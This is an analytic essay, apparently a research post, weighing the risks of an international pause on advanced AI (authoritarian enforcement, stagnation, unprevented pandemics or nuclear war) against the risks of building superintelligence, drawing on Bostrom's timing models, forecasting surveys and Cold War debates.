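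MIRI likewise considers the risk of authoritarian lock-in relatively low if countries build the off switch together, but more severe if one country has already used AI to gain a decisive advantage and then imposes a halt on the others. The draft treaty falls between a world government and a loose agreement. The United States and China would initially make up the council that runs it, and they could put heavy pressure on countries that refused to join, first through sanctions and then by disrupting their AI projects in other ways. The rivalry between the two should stop either from ruling the world through the treaty, but it would do less to protect people from their own governments, which might welcome an international duty to monitor their citizens.

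Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the treaty's powers, and they propose narrow legal authority, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. Their main reply is that building superintelligence could concentrate power even more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. That may be a good reason to accept the risk, but a pause could still lead to authoritarian enforcement.

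Unless the rulers exempted themselves, a pause would at least deny the regime an obedient AI army, so it would still depend on human police and soldiers. But the enforcers would control most of the world's chips, and surveillance that could detect secret experiments on home computers could also detect opposition parties.

Even a regime that ended might leave lasting damage. Barnett points out that East Germans still vote differently from West Germans, decades after reunification. The example is fairly reassuring, though, because East Germany's police state collapsed without a war and its former subjects now vote in free elections. Someone who gives weight to future generations would consider a few decades of repression far less bad than permanent tyranny, but it could still ruin the lives of most people now alive.

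The worst version would combine permanent surveillance with rulers who used it to persecute people. A pause would not itself make rulers cruel, but institutions that give a few officials power over everyone would attract cruel people. Under leximin, that possibility counts in full if it is realistic. It is probably too far-fetched to include among the outcomes of a chip-based pause with a fixed end date, but it is much harder to dismiss for an open-ended ban that has to cover every computer on Earth.

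## A pause that ends in stagnation

A pause could avoid repression and still leave humanity poorer and sicker than it needed to be, for a few years or forever. How bad this would be depends mostly on how long it lasted.

### Delay, permanent ban and the end of progress

A delay postpones advanced AI for a limited time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a 12-month pause by a developer ahead of its rivals, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models pauses of 24 and 36 months that competitors agree on. Under a permanent ban, nobody ever builds AI more capable than today's, but medicine, energy and other technology may keep improving. Under a lasting end to progress, those fields stop improving too.

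Whether any of these is a catastrophe depends on the standard of badness:

| Standard | Ten-year delay | Permanent ban | Lasting end to progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among people now alive | Only if missed cures count | Only if missed cures count | Only if missed cures count |
| Survivors' lives | No | No | Probably not |
| Permanence | No | Yes, if it really lasts | Yes |
| Long-run value lost | No | Probably | Yes |

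The gap between a delay and a ban is largest for total utilitarians. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimated that every second of delay in settling the nearby galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades uses up almost none of the time available, while extinction loses all of it. Since one percent of a billion years is ten million years, Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year pause is worth it if it cuts the risk by more than one in 100 million.

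A permanent ban is harder to defend than a temporary pause, because it could lead to the permanent stagnation that Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe. Without advanced AI, humanity might never leave the solar system.

### The cost of waiting for people now alive

Someone who cares only about existing people has more reason to hurry, because those people have to live long enough to benefit. *Astronomical Waste* already made this point, and Bostrom (2026) works out its implications in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and an aligned superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

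Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it kept everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. Suppose that launching it immediately has a probability $x$ of killing everyone. Launching then raises average life expectancy if

$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40, \quad \text{or} \quad x < 1 - \frac{40}{1400} \approx 97\%.$$

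If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the break-even risk would be 33%.

This compares launching now with never launching. In a second model, safety research reduces the risk while people wait. Let $p_0$ be the risk today, $r$ the rate at which it falls, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ the annual death rates before and after a successful launch. The wait that gives people the longest expected life is

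$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}\right).$$

If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best wait is about nine years. If it is extremely high and hardly falls, it is best never to launch. So even a calculation that ignores future generations often supports a pause of several years. Bostrom thinks the best time to pause would be after developers can build human-level AI but before they deploy it widely, because they could then run safety tests on the real system.

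The model also overstates the harm of short delays. Its assumed death rate of one person in 40 each year would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Most people now alive are young and will die decades from now. With the actual death rate of about 0.8%, the formula gives a wait of about 11 years instead of eight months, or somewhat less than 11 years because the death rate rises as today's population ages.

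How much people value a very long or very rich life matters just as much. Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask in *The Economics of p(doom)* what risk of immediate extinction a benevolent planner would accept for AI that raised economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. The answer is about 0.28% if extra consumption soon stops adding much to welfare, and about 45% if its value falls off more slowly. Both assumptions are within the range economists use.

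### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for racing ahead abhorrent. He objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and looks at their well-being rather than what they want. Häggström doubts the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

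Häggström expects Bostrom to answer such complaints by saying that he was only exploring one moral view. Häggström considers this a motte-and-bailey tactic, which means arguing for something bold and retreating to something modest when challenged. Bostrom did give other critics a similar answer in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he wrote that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it could be one part of a more plausible view. He accepted that people might quote the paper misleadingly. He answered a related complaint, that the paper leaves the decision to a utilitarian planner, by saying that anyone can analyze a choice without settling who should make it.

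This is a fair defense of the paper as philosophy, but it leaves little practical support for launching early, because even mild concern for future generations changes the result. One reader took the example with a 20% starting risk and recalculated it for people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations. The wait grew from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk of extinction at launch fell from about 19% to about 6%.

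Another reader pointed out that the arithmetic behind the 97% would equally favor killing 97% of humanity so that everyone else could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that he meant 97% only as the point at which life expectancy stops rising, not as an acceptable risk. He added that actively killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that he had picked the 1,400-year figure "somewhat arbitrarily".

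### What leximin can use

The 97% figure comes from weighting lifespans by their probabilities, which leximin doesn't do. In years of remaining life, the possible outcomes are {0, 1,400} for launching superintelligence and {40} for never launching it. Leximin therefore favors never launching, even if the risk of extinction is one in a billion. But humanity could also die out without superintelligence, so the second list should be {0, 40}. The worst outcomes then tie, so leximin compares the second-worst and favors launching, with 1,400 years against 40, even if the risk is 99%. If launching could also lead to a takeover that leaves survivors only 20 years, its second-worst outcome falls to 20 years, and leximin again favors never launching.

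Bostrom's break-even figure therefore can't settle the comparison, but his estimate of 40 remaining years of life is useful. Under a permanent ban in a free society, people now alive would live about as long as they already expect to, probably in somewhat greater comfort. They would miss out on another 1,360 years, a huge loss if those years were really available. But they would also lose those years under an authoritarian pause or after a nuclear war, so the loss doesn't make a ban worse than the other bad outcomes of pausing.

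### How a delay could become a permanent ban

Bostrom worries that a short moratorium might become permanent without anyone choosing that. Whenever the date for launching superintelligence arrived, the people in charge might hesitate, as people who have resolved to swim often do at the edge of cold water. They also tend to be neither very old nor very sick, so they can wait. Decades later, when they can't, a new group with its own reasons for delay will have replaced them.

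He expects competition to prevent this in most cases. A company that pauses alone has a strong reason to resume once a rival catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, especially if it came from a political movement that made the idea of superintelligence shameful. The greatest danger is a tightly enforced global ban, because nobody could continue the work.

If Bostrom's model were run again each year for whoever was then alive, the recommended wait would shrink by a year each time, as long as safety research kept reducing the risk. The wait would therefore end, although one reader feared it would go on forever. Another reader expected a global pause to end once the world agreed either that AI was safe or that the risk was worth taking. That might take a very long time without making the pause permanent.

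A permanent ban would have to survive every change of government for as long as humanity lasted. The methods that might let a regime preserve its aims for millions of years mostly depend on advanced AI, which the ban would forbid. Unless the enforcers secretly kept such AI, a ban lasting centuries seems much more likely than one lasting forever. If humanity has a million years ahead of it, it would lose at most 0.1% of its future to a ban that ended after 1,000 years.

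### Whether progress would stop

Economic growth predates AI, and most of it would probably continue under a ban. Growiec and Prettner describe a world without transformative AI (AI that does every economically valuable task better than people) as "more of the same". They assume growth of 1.75% a year, in line with the past. At that rate, consumption doubles in 40 years and rises almost sixfold in a century.

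Growth might be slower than that, because populations are aging, research is yielding diminishing returns, and countries have to cut carbon emissions. Growiec and Prettner cite a forecast by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, of persistently weak growth until 2100. This is the best evidence for expecting something like stagnation without advanced AI, but economies would still grow under that forecast. Growiec and Prettner also think that narrow AI could offset some of the slowdown.

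Assuming that the economy won't grow without advanced AI can make risky AI look better than it is. The economist Chad Jones modeled how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone, and assumed that growth would stop once the AI was turned off. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's *The AI Dilemma* by adding ordinary growth of 2% a year. In one case, the optimal running time fell from 37 years to 15, and in another, the best choice became never to turn the AI on. The change was modest in most of the other cases.

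A pause would also leave today's AI in place, and people could keep finding new uses for it. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates that narrow AI alone would raise economic growth by a small to moderate amount. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that technology, including AI, could bring very ambitious benefits without the autonomy and generality of superintelligence.

Patients would probably benefit slowly from advanced AI. Bostrom doubts that even AI close to human level would cut death rates soon, because many new treatments must pass long clinical trials and then take more time to reach most of the world. More capable AI might speed up the research before those trials, so a pause would still slow science down.

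Medicine might improve enough during a pause to reduce the harm of waiting. Bostrom considers a case where people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, since most people now alive could expect to live to see it. He told one critic that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile, although that progress has been slow so far.

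Whether a pause leads to stagnation depends partly on its rules. If existing models can do AI research, governments might restrict how people use them, and limits on chips could make computing more expensive for everyone. Bostrom also fears that a pause could cause a recession and make people so pessimistic that they fight over what they already have. A reader replied that the world economy was prosperous before advanced AI and hardly depends on it. An abrupt halt could still hurt companies that have invested heavily in AI, but economies usually recover from recessions.

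Progress would end altogether only if something stopped research in general. A world government might do this to protect its own power, or a disaster might destroy the laboratories and universities. The regime or the disaster would then be a bigger problem than the lack of advanced AI.

### Where stagnation ranks among the outcomes of pausing

A permanent ban enforced by a repressive regime would have all the harms of a permanent ban in a free society, plus repression, so it would be worse for survivors and no better by any other standard. Stagnation could therefore be the second-worst outcome of pausing only for someone who thinks that a ban could last forever but that permanent repression is unrealistic. That position is hard to defend, because a ban could hardly last forever without enforcement.

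A pandemic or nuclear war that killed billions of people would also be worse than stagnation for anyone who counts deaths or cares how survivors live. For a total utilitarian, who also counts the long-run future, stagnation could at most tie with the worst disasters. A permanent ban might prevent most of what humanity could have achieved, while a war followed by full recovery would prevent very little of it. But leximin compares the worst version of each outcome, and a war from which civilization never recovered would prevent at least as much as the ban.

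## Disasters that advanced AI might have prevented

A pause could also leave humanity exposed to a disaster that advanced AI might have prevented, such as an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war, an asteroid impact or a supervolcano eruption. Any of these might conceivably kill everyone. Extinction would be the worst outcome, so only a disaster with survivors can be the second-worst outcome of pausing.

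### Which disasters leave survivors

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, set the superforecasters' median answers beside the estimates that Ord had published in 2020:

| Disaster | Catastrophe by 2100 (superforecasters) | Extinction by 2100 (superforecasters) | Existential catastrophe by 2120 (Ord) |
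|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and similar natural disasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.01% |

A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The tournament counted a population below 5,000 as extinct, so some of its extinctions would leave survivors. Dividing the superforecasters' median probability of catastrophe by their median probability of extinction gives roughly one extinction for every 80 catastrophic pandemics, every 54 catastrophic nuclear wars and every 12 natural catastrophes. So they thought that even a disaster on this scale would very probably leave survivors.

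A virus could kill everyone only if it reached the most isolated communities on Earth and killed everybody it infected. A nuclear war would destroy cities, and the smoke might then block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. But the researcher Luisa Rodriguez, interviewed by 80,000 Hours, doubts that such a "nuclear winter" would kill everyone. A supervolcano would also do most of its damage by darkening the sky. A large enough asteroid could kill everyone, but impacts of that size are extremely rare.

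Ord and the superforecasters disagree most about engineered pandemics, for which Ord's figure is 330 times theirs. Ord was estimating the loss of humanity's long-term potential, which is broader than extinction, but this can hardly explain the whole gap. Ord considered engineered pandemics much more dangerous than nuclear war, but *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both groups in the tournament thought biological risks less likely than nuclear war or AI to cause a catastrophe or extinction.

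More recent forecasts concern smaller disasters. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a 2024 study, asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people (about 0.1% of humanity) by 2045. PR Newswire reported median estimates of 5% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters.

The pandemic forecasts use an even lower threshold for severity. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. COVID-19 killed millions and came nowhere near ending civilization, so these newer figures provide little evidence about disasters that could be the second-worst outcome.

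### Risk that builds up over time

Most of the risk of launching superintelligence comes at the launch, whereas the risk of a nuclear war or pandemic recurs every year. In Bostrom's surgery analogy, a patient with heart disease is much more likely to die on the operating table than on any given day without an operation, but the daily risks add up.

Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, makes this point about a yearly risk of one in 1,000. If the risk stays the same, the chance of at least one nuclear war in 50 years is

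$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{50} \approx 4.9\%.$$

An annual risk of one in 1,000 amounts to a 9.5% chance over a century and 63% over a thousand years. That annual figure is reasonable because it falls between the 2024 forecasts, which were equivalent to about 0.24% a year for the experts and 0.05% for the superforecasters.

The risk of nuclear war varies over time, though. Bunn notes that President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at one in three. In 2022, US agencies estimated a 50% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. Much of the danger comes from a few crises, so governments could lower the long-run risk by avoiding some of them.

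Bostrom also summarizes a 2021 model by Binder that weighs the two kinds of risk against each other. Let $h$ be the yearly risk of extinction from everything except AI, $p$ the risk that a launch would cause extinction, and $r$ the rate at which safety research reduces $p$. Waiting a little longer makes a successful launch more likely but gives other disasters more time to strike. The two effects balance when

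$$\frac{r\,p}{1-p} = h, \quad \text{or} \quad p = \frac{h}{h+r}.$$

If $h$ is 0.1% and $r$ is 10%, humanity should launch once $p$ has fallen to about 1%. If $p$ starts at 20%, that takes 30 years. But 0.1% is a high figure for extinction, as opposed to war. The superforecasters' estimates for nuclear war, disease and natural disasters add up to only about 0.001% a year, which would make the wait around 75 years. Ord's higher estimates give about 40 years. So the risk of extinction from other causes is a poor reason to rush, at least while safety research is making progress. However, the model leaves out disasters that humanity survives and ordinary deaths during the wait.

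Leximin doesn't use these probabilities, but they affect which outcomes are realistic enough to include. If the chance of a nuclear war is one in 1,000 a year, the chance during a two-year pause is 0.2%, which some people would ignore. The chance during a pause that lasts for generations is much harder to ignore.

### Whether advanced AI would have prevented the disaster

Bostrom thinks that an aligned superintelligence could help countries avoid war, counter new bioweapons and advise on decisions that affect the whole world. But a disaster would be a consequence of pausing only if, without the pause, safe AI would have arrived in time and supplied something that people lacked, and people would have used it.

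There is quite a good case that advanced AI could prevent pandemics. It could spot an unfamiliar disease in hospital data sooner, and then design vaccines and drugs against it. But vaccine design is often no longer the slow part. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but US regulators didn't authorize it until December. Most of that time went on testing the vaccine and preparing to make it in bulk. AI might speed up that work too, but trials would still have to wait for participants' immune systems to respond.

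Some of the best defenses don't need better AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to estimate the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

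To prevent nuclear war, an AI would have to work through diplomacy. It might recognize a false alarm, predict a rival's reaction, or find a settlement acceptable to both sides. But leaders on both sides would have to trust it, and they already ignore much good advice. Bunn recommends avoiding military crises between nuclear powers, and negotiating with and reassuring opponents when crises occur, all of which governments can do now. A superintelligence powerful enough to stop a war against the leaders' wishes would make people worry about a takeover.

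Asteroids are the weakest case for advanced AI. Astronomers have already found most of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometer across, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. With years of warning, existing technology might well be enough to deflect an asteroid. AI could help search telescope images for the objects that remain, but ordinary software already does much of that work. A large comet discovered only months before impact would be harder to stop.

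Nobody knows how to stop a supervolcano from erupting, but a superintelligence might find a way. Still, the main threat to people far from the volcano would be hunger, and people can prepare for that without AI. 80,000 Hours' *Civilisation resilience* recommends developing foods that don't depend on normal harvests and building refuges to shield some people from a catastrophe. The same foods would help after an asteroid impact or a nuclear war.

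### How AI adds to the same risks

AI can also make some of these disasters more likely. Euronews' *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (2026) describes a study by a Lancet commission of 37 experts, who compared 17 threats to health by how many years of healthy life people might lose to them. The top two were nuclear war and the malicious use of AI, which includes using AI to develop bioweapons.

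A pause would leave in place existing AI systems that could raise the risk of nuclear war. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) argues that these systems could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) reports a similar warning from Nobel laureates who met at the Vatican.

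Researchers have tested the danger from bioweapons more directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. They were trying to produce a harmless virus. Half of them could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 without the usual safety filters.

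Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, but so few people finished that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource.

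The trial made the job easier than it would be in reality by supplying the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and by splitting the work into separate tasks. But it tested novices, and people with some training might benefit much more from AI.

The models are also out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. On one task, assembling pieces of DNA, only 29 people in the AI group had used the right materials and method, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original data had suggested that 56 people had the right materials, which put the success rate at 21% and made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle. The AI had often given bad advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

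A repeat of the trial with current models could therefore find a larger effect. The effect is already large for work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI beat novices who had only the internet, and sometimes beat experts. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

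Results from later in 2026 don't settle whether this carries over to a laboratory. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that neither of two recent models gave novices much help in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, but the trial was very small and involved no laboratory work. Turner's *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (2026) describes a Chinese laboratory in which AI agents plan experiments and run the equipment. That could reduce the need for practical skill, though people still built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and fixed its breakdowns. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) that inexperience was never much of a safeguard, because the simplest forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills.

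Evidence of this kind will probably keep lagging behind the technology. According to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Expectations have lagged too. Most experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but an OpenAI model had done so by April 2025. The median expert had said AI this capable would raise the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%.

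In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters about the risk of such an outbreak in 2028, before and after they learned the trial's results. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, but they said they would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

Continued AI development might make pandemics more likely for a while before making them less likely. That weakens the claim that AI would have prevented an engineered pandemic during a pause, since the attackers might have needed the better AI too. The objection doesn't apply to asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions, because AI doesn't make them more likely.

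### Whether civilization would recover

Where these disasters rank depends largely on whether they are permanent. *Update on civilizational collapse research* concludes that several kinds of collapse have more than a 1% chance of happening in the next hundred years, but that most would be temporary and complete recovery is likely.

Recovery time depends on how far civilization falls. Existential Crunch's *How long until recovery after collapse?* divides history into stages, starting with the change from foraging to farming, followed by the growth of pre-industrial societies. Humans foraged for most of their roughly 300,000 years and began to farm only about 12,000 years ago, so survivors who kept their crops and livestock would skip the slowest stage. They would also have books, tools and scrap metal. But people have already burned much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach. A pandemic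 would leave farms and factories standing, which should make recovery easier than after a nuclear war.

Even a slow recovery would probably succeed if nothing else went wrong. If natural disasters would wipe out the survivors once in a million years on average, the survivors would have a 99% chance of lasting the 10,000 years they might need to rebuild. If being few and poor made them ten times as vulnerable, the chance would still be about 90%. The greater danger may be that they never rebuild, or that they rebuild nuclear weapons and fight another war.

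None of this is well established. 80,000 Hours warns that there has been very little research on surviving a collapse and that its own optimism could be mistaken. *Adaptation to and recovery from global catastrophe*, a 2013 paper, describes recovery as highly complex and uncertain. Historians can study the fall of Rome, but its neighbors survived, and no collapse has affected the whole world at once.

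For a total utilitarian, the worst version of these disasters is a permanent collapse. Leximin ignores how likely each outcome is, so evidence that recovery is likely helps the case for pausing only if it makes permanent collapse too far-fetched to include. The existing research is probably too limited to show that.

Someone who ranks outcomes by the number of deaths would care much less about whether humanity recovers, and would consider a pandemic that spared only a few thousand people barely better than extinction. Ranked by the quality of survivors' lives, these disasters are bad but not the worst imaginable. Many people would starve or die of disease, but nobody would keep people alive to make them suffer, as a vindictive ruler might.

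## How experts and the public rank these outcomes

Nobody appears to have asked a large group of people to rank extinction, AI takeover, dictatorship, a police state, stagnation and a global pandemic by how bad they would be. The evidence on how people rank catastrophes comes from narrower surveys and from the Cold War, when many people debated whether nuclear war or communist rule would be worse.

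### Extinction compared with near-extinction

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Of the 257 British participants who saw this plain version, 213 (83%) ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst.

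The researchers then asked those 213 people which gap was bigger, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. Just 23% chose the second gap, as Parfit did. He thought it was bigger because only extinction ends humanity's future.

Other participants saw different versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third version reminded people that survivors could recover and go on to a long future, and a fourth promised that any survivors' descendants would live in a utopia. The table shows how many people thought the second gap was bigger, among those who had ranked extinction worst and no catastrophe best:

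| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that most people think about the victims and overlook the long-term future unless someone points it out. The pattern was similar in the British sample (1,251 people) and the US sample (855 people), although the effect of the sterility version was not statistically significant in the United States.

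These percentages concern the sizes of the gaps, which leximin ignores. People first ranked the outcomes, and that ranking is more relevant and was much less controversial. In the plain version, 88% of the Americans and 90% of the people devoted to reducing existential risk put extinction last and no catastrophe first, but only 66% of the Oxford students did. The other third of the students must have thought that something was worse than extinction or better than no catastrophe.

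More recent surveys also found a minority who don't consider extinction bad. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed two US samples and one Chinese sample. In each sample, 66% to 70% of people said that extinction within the next century would be bad, 7% to 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. Someone who doesn't think extinction is bad could easily rank a miserable future below it.

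Most participants imagined extinction as a catastrophe that caused great suffering, and considered painful extinction worse than painless extinction. Their answers therefore partly reflect how bad the suffering would be, not only how bad it would be for humanity to end.

Surveys about priorities are even less helpful. Americans in one of the studies ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight social goals, below improving healthcare and reducing homelessness. But people might rank it low because they think extinction is unlikely or hard to prevent. In a separate experiment, Coleman and colleagues first asked some participants how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. The question led them to set a lower threshold for extinction than other participants did (a median of 9.5% rather than 20%), but they gave preventing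 extinction no higher priority when they compared it directly with other goals. So people's priorities may be a poor guide to how bad they think an outcome is.

### Surveys about AI

The best-known question AI researchers have answered about catastrophe combines two outcomes. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 and asked some of them how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

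A researcher who thought extinction had a 5% chance and disempowerment had none would give the same answer as one who thought the reverse. The wording also puts some kinds of disempowerment in the same class as extinction, but whether they belong there is part of what a ranking has to determine. In the small reader poll described earlier, about 80% of respondents didn't count disempowerment as doom.

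The answers also depended on the wording. Grace and colleagues asked a different group about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by humans' inability to control AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause these outcomes, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined, yet the median answer was higher, at 10%. Other surveys have since used the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used a version of it at Harvard, where the median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. The high figure isn't surprising, because the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk. It also doesn't separate extinction from disempowerment.

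Public statements by AI leaders are often just as broad. Scher and colleagues cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of a civilization-wide catastrophe at 10–25%. Such a catastrophe could mean extinction, a collapse or a dictatorship.

Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much concern 11 possible harms from AI deserved. False information such as deepfakes ranked first, with 86% calling for substantial or extreme concern. Authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations also ranked high, at 73%. These figures don't measure severity alone, since, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, people might be concerned about something because it is disastrous, because it is likely, or both.

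*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a ranking by severity. In it, 118 AI experts and 396 registered US voters separately rated the likelihood and impact of 18 risks. Both groups thought existential risks were less likely than economic or ethical ones but would do more harm. The existential risks were extinction, the collapse of civilization, and a dystopia in which AI replaces the world's governments and rules in a way most people find unacceptable.

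Those three are harder to rank against each other. The impact scale ended at "catastrophic", so anyone who gave the dystopia the top score could not rate extinction higher. People who expected the dystopia to have a large impact also tended to expect the same of extinction (the correlation was 0.73 for experts and 0.66 for voters), but this doesn't show which they considered worse.

The survey is also a poor guide to how people rank human dictatorship. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked how likely authoritarian states were to gain an advantage in AI and force their values on the rest of the world. But when they asked about the impact of this risk, they asked only how much "losing an AI race" would matter. None of the 18 risks was a result of pausing AI. Only about 1.5% of the invited experts took part.

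Opinion polls show support for caution but not what people would give up for it. Roussel and colleagues cite a finding that 64% of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Someone could agree with this and still prefer the risks of superintelligence to a police state.

### Nuclear war or communist rule

During the Cold War, people compared possible extinction directly with possible dictatorship. They usually asked whether it was better to be "red or dead", meaning to live under communism or die in a nuclear war.

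In 1958, the philosophers Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook debated in the magazine *The New Leader* whether nuclear war or communist rule would be worse. Russell chose nuclear war because it could end the human race, while he expected communist rule to soften over time, as he thought Mongol rule had in the two generations between Genghis Khan and Kublai Khan.

The Harvard Crimson's *Distinguished Dissenter* quotes a passage in which Russell admits that the preference for no world over a communist one is "difficult to refute by abstract argument". But he thought that people with that preference should question their right to impose it, by death, on everyone who disagreed. The Harvard Crimson adds that the book containing this passage never advocates surrender. Russell could consistently think that communist rule was the lesser evil and still want to avoid both outcomes.

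Hook ranked communist rule lower, because he thought that people who would accept anything to survive had given up what made survival worthwhile. A few years later, Hook (1962) also called it "patently absurd" to think that nuclear war and surrender were the only alternatives, since the balance of terror was already a third option. He was convinced that the West could prevent nuclear war by being prepared to fight one, and he warned that disarming might leave it "both Red and Dead". A pause on AI could fail in a similar way if enforcement became repressive and someone still built a misaligned superintelligence in secret.

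In a 1958 book about the atom bomb, the German philosopher Karl Jaspers described two threats of comparable size. The bomb could destroy all life, and totalitarian rule could destroy everything that made life worth living. He thought people might therefore be justified in risking humanity's existence to prevent totalitarian rule. This is weaker than claiming that extinction would be better than totalitarian rule, because someone can accept a risk of an outcome without preferring it.

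Ordinary people were divided too. Time magazine reported that in a British Gallup poll taken during a crisis over Berlin, 31% preferred living under communism, 21% preferred nuclear war, and 48% refused to answer. According to *Better Dead Than Red*, an online history of American civil defense, 82% of Americans in a 1961 poll preferred nuclear war to communism. The two groups may have been imagining different wars. Only 3% of the British thought they had a good chance of surviving an all-out nuclear war, and people who expected to survive had more reason to prefer fighting.

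### The case for ranking extinction lower

In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, McMahan (1986) gives the most careful defense of Russell's ranking. He points out that "better red than dead" could be a judgment about oneself, one's country, everyone now alive, or future generations as well. Many people who wouldn't want to live under Soviet rule might still accept that it would be better for humanity than nuclear war.

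McMahan believes war would be worse than Soviet rule for nearly everyone. Most people under Soviet rule found life worth living, and he expects most people in the West would too. The survivors of a war would probably lose their freedom anyway, because any government that emerged from the ruins would have to be authoritarian. People in many poor countries might be no worse off under Soviet domination than they already were. But McMahan gives the most weight to ensuring that future generations exist, even if they would live under Soviet rule.

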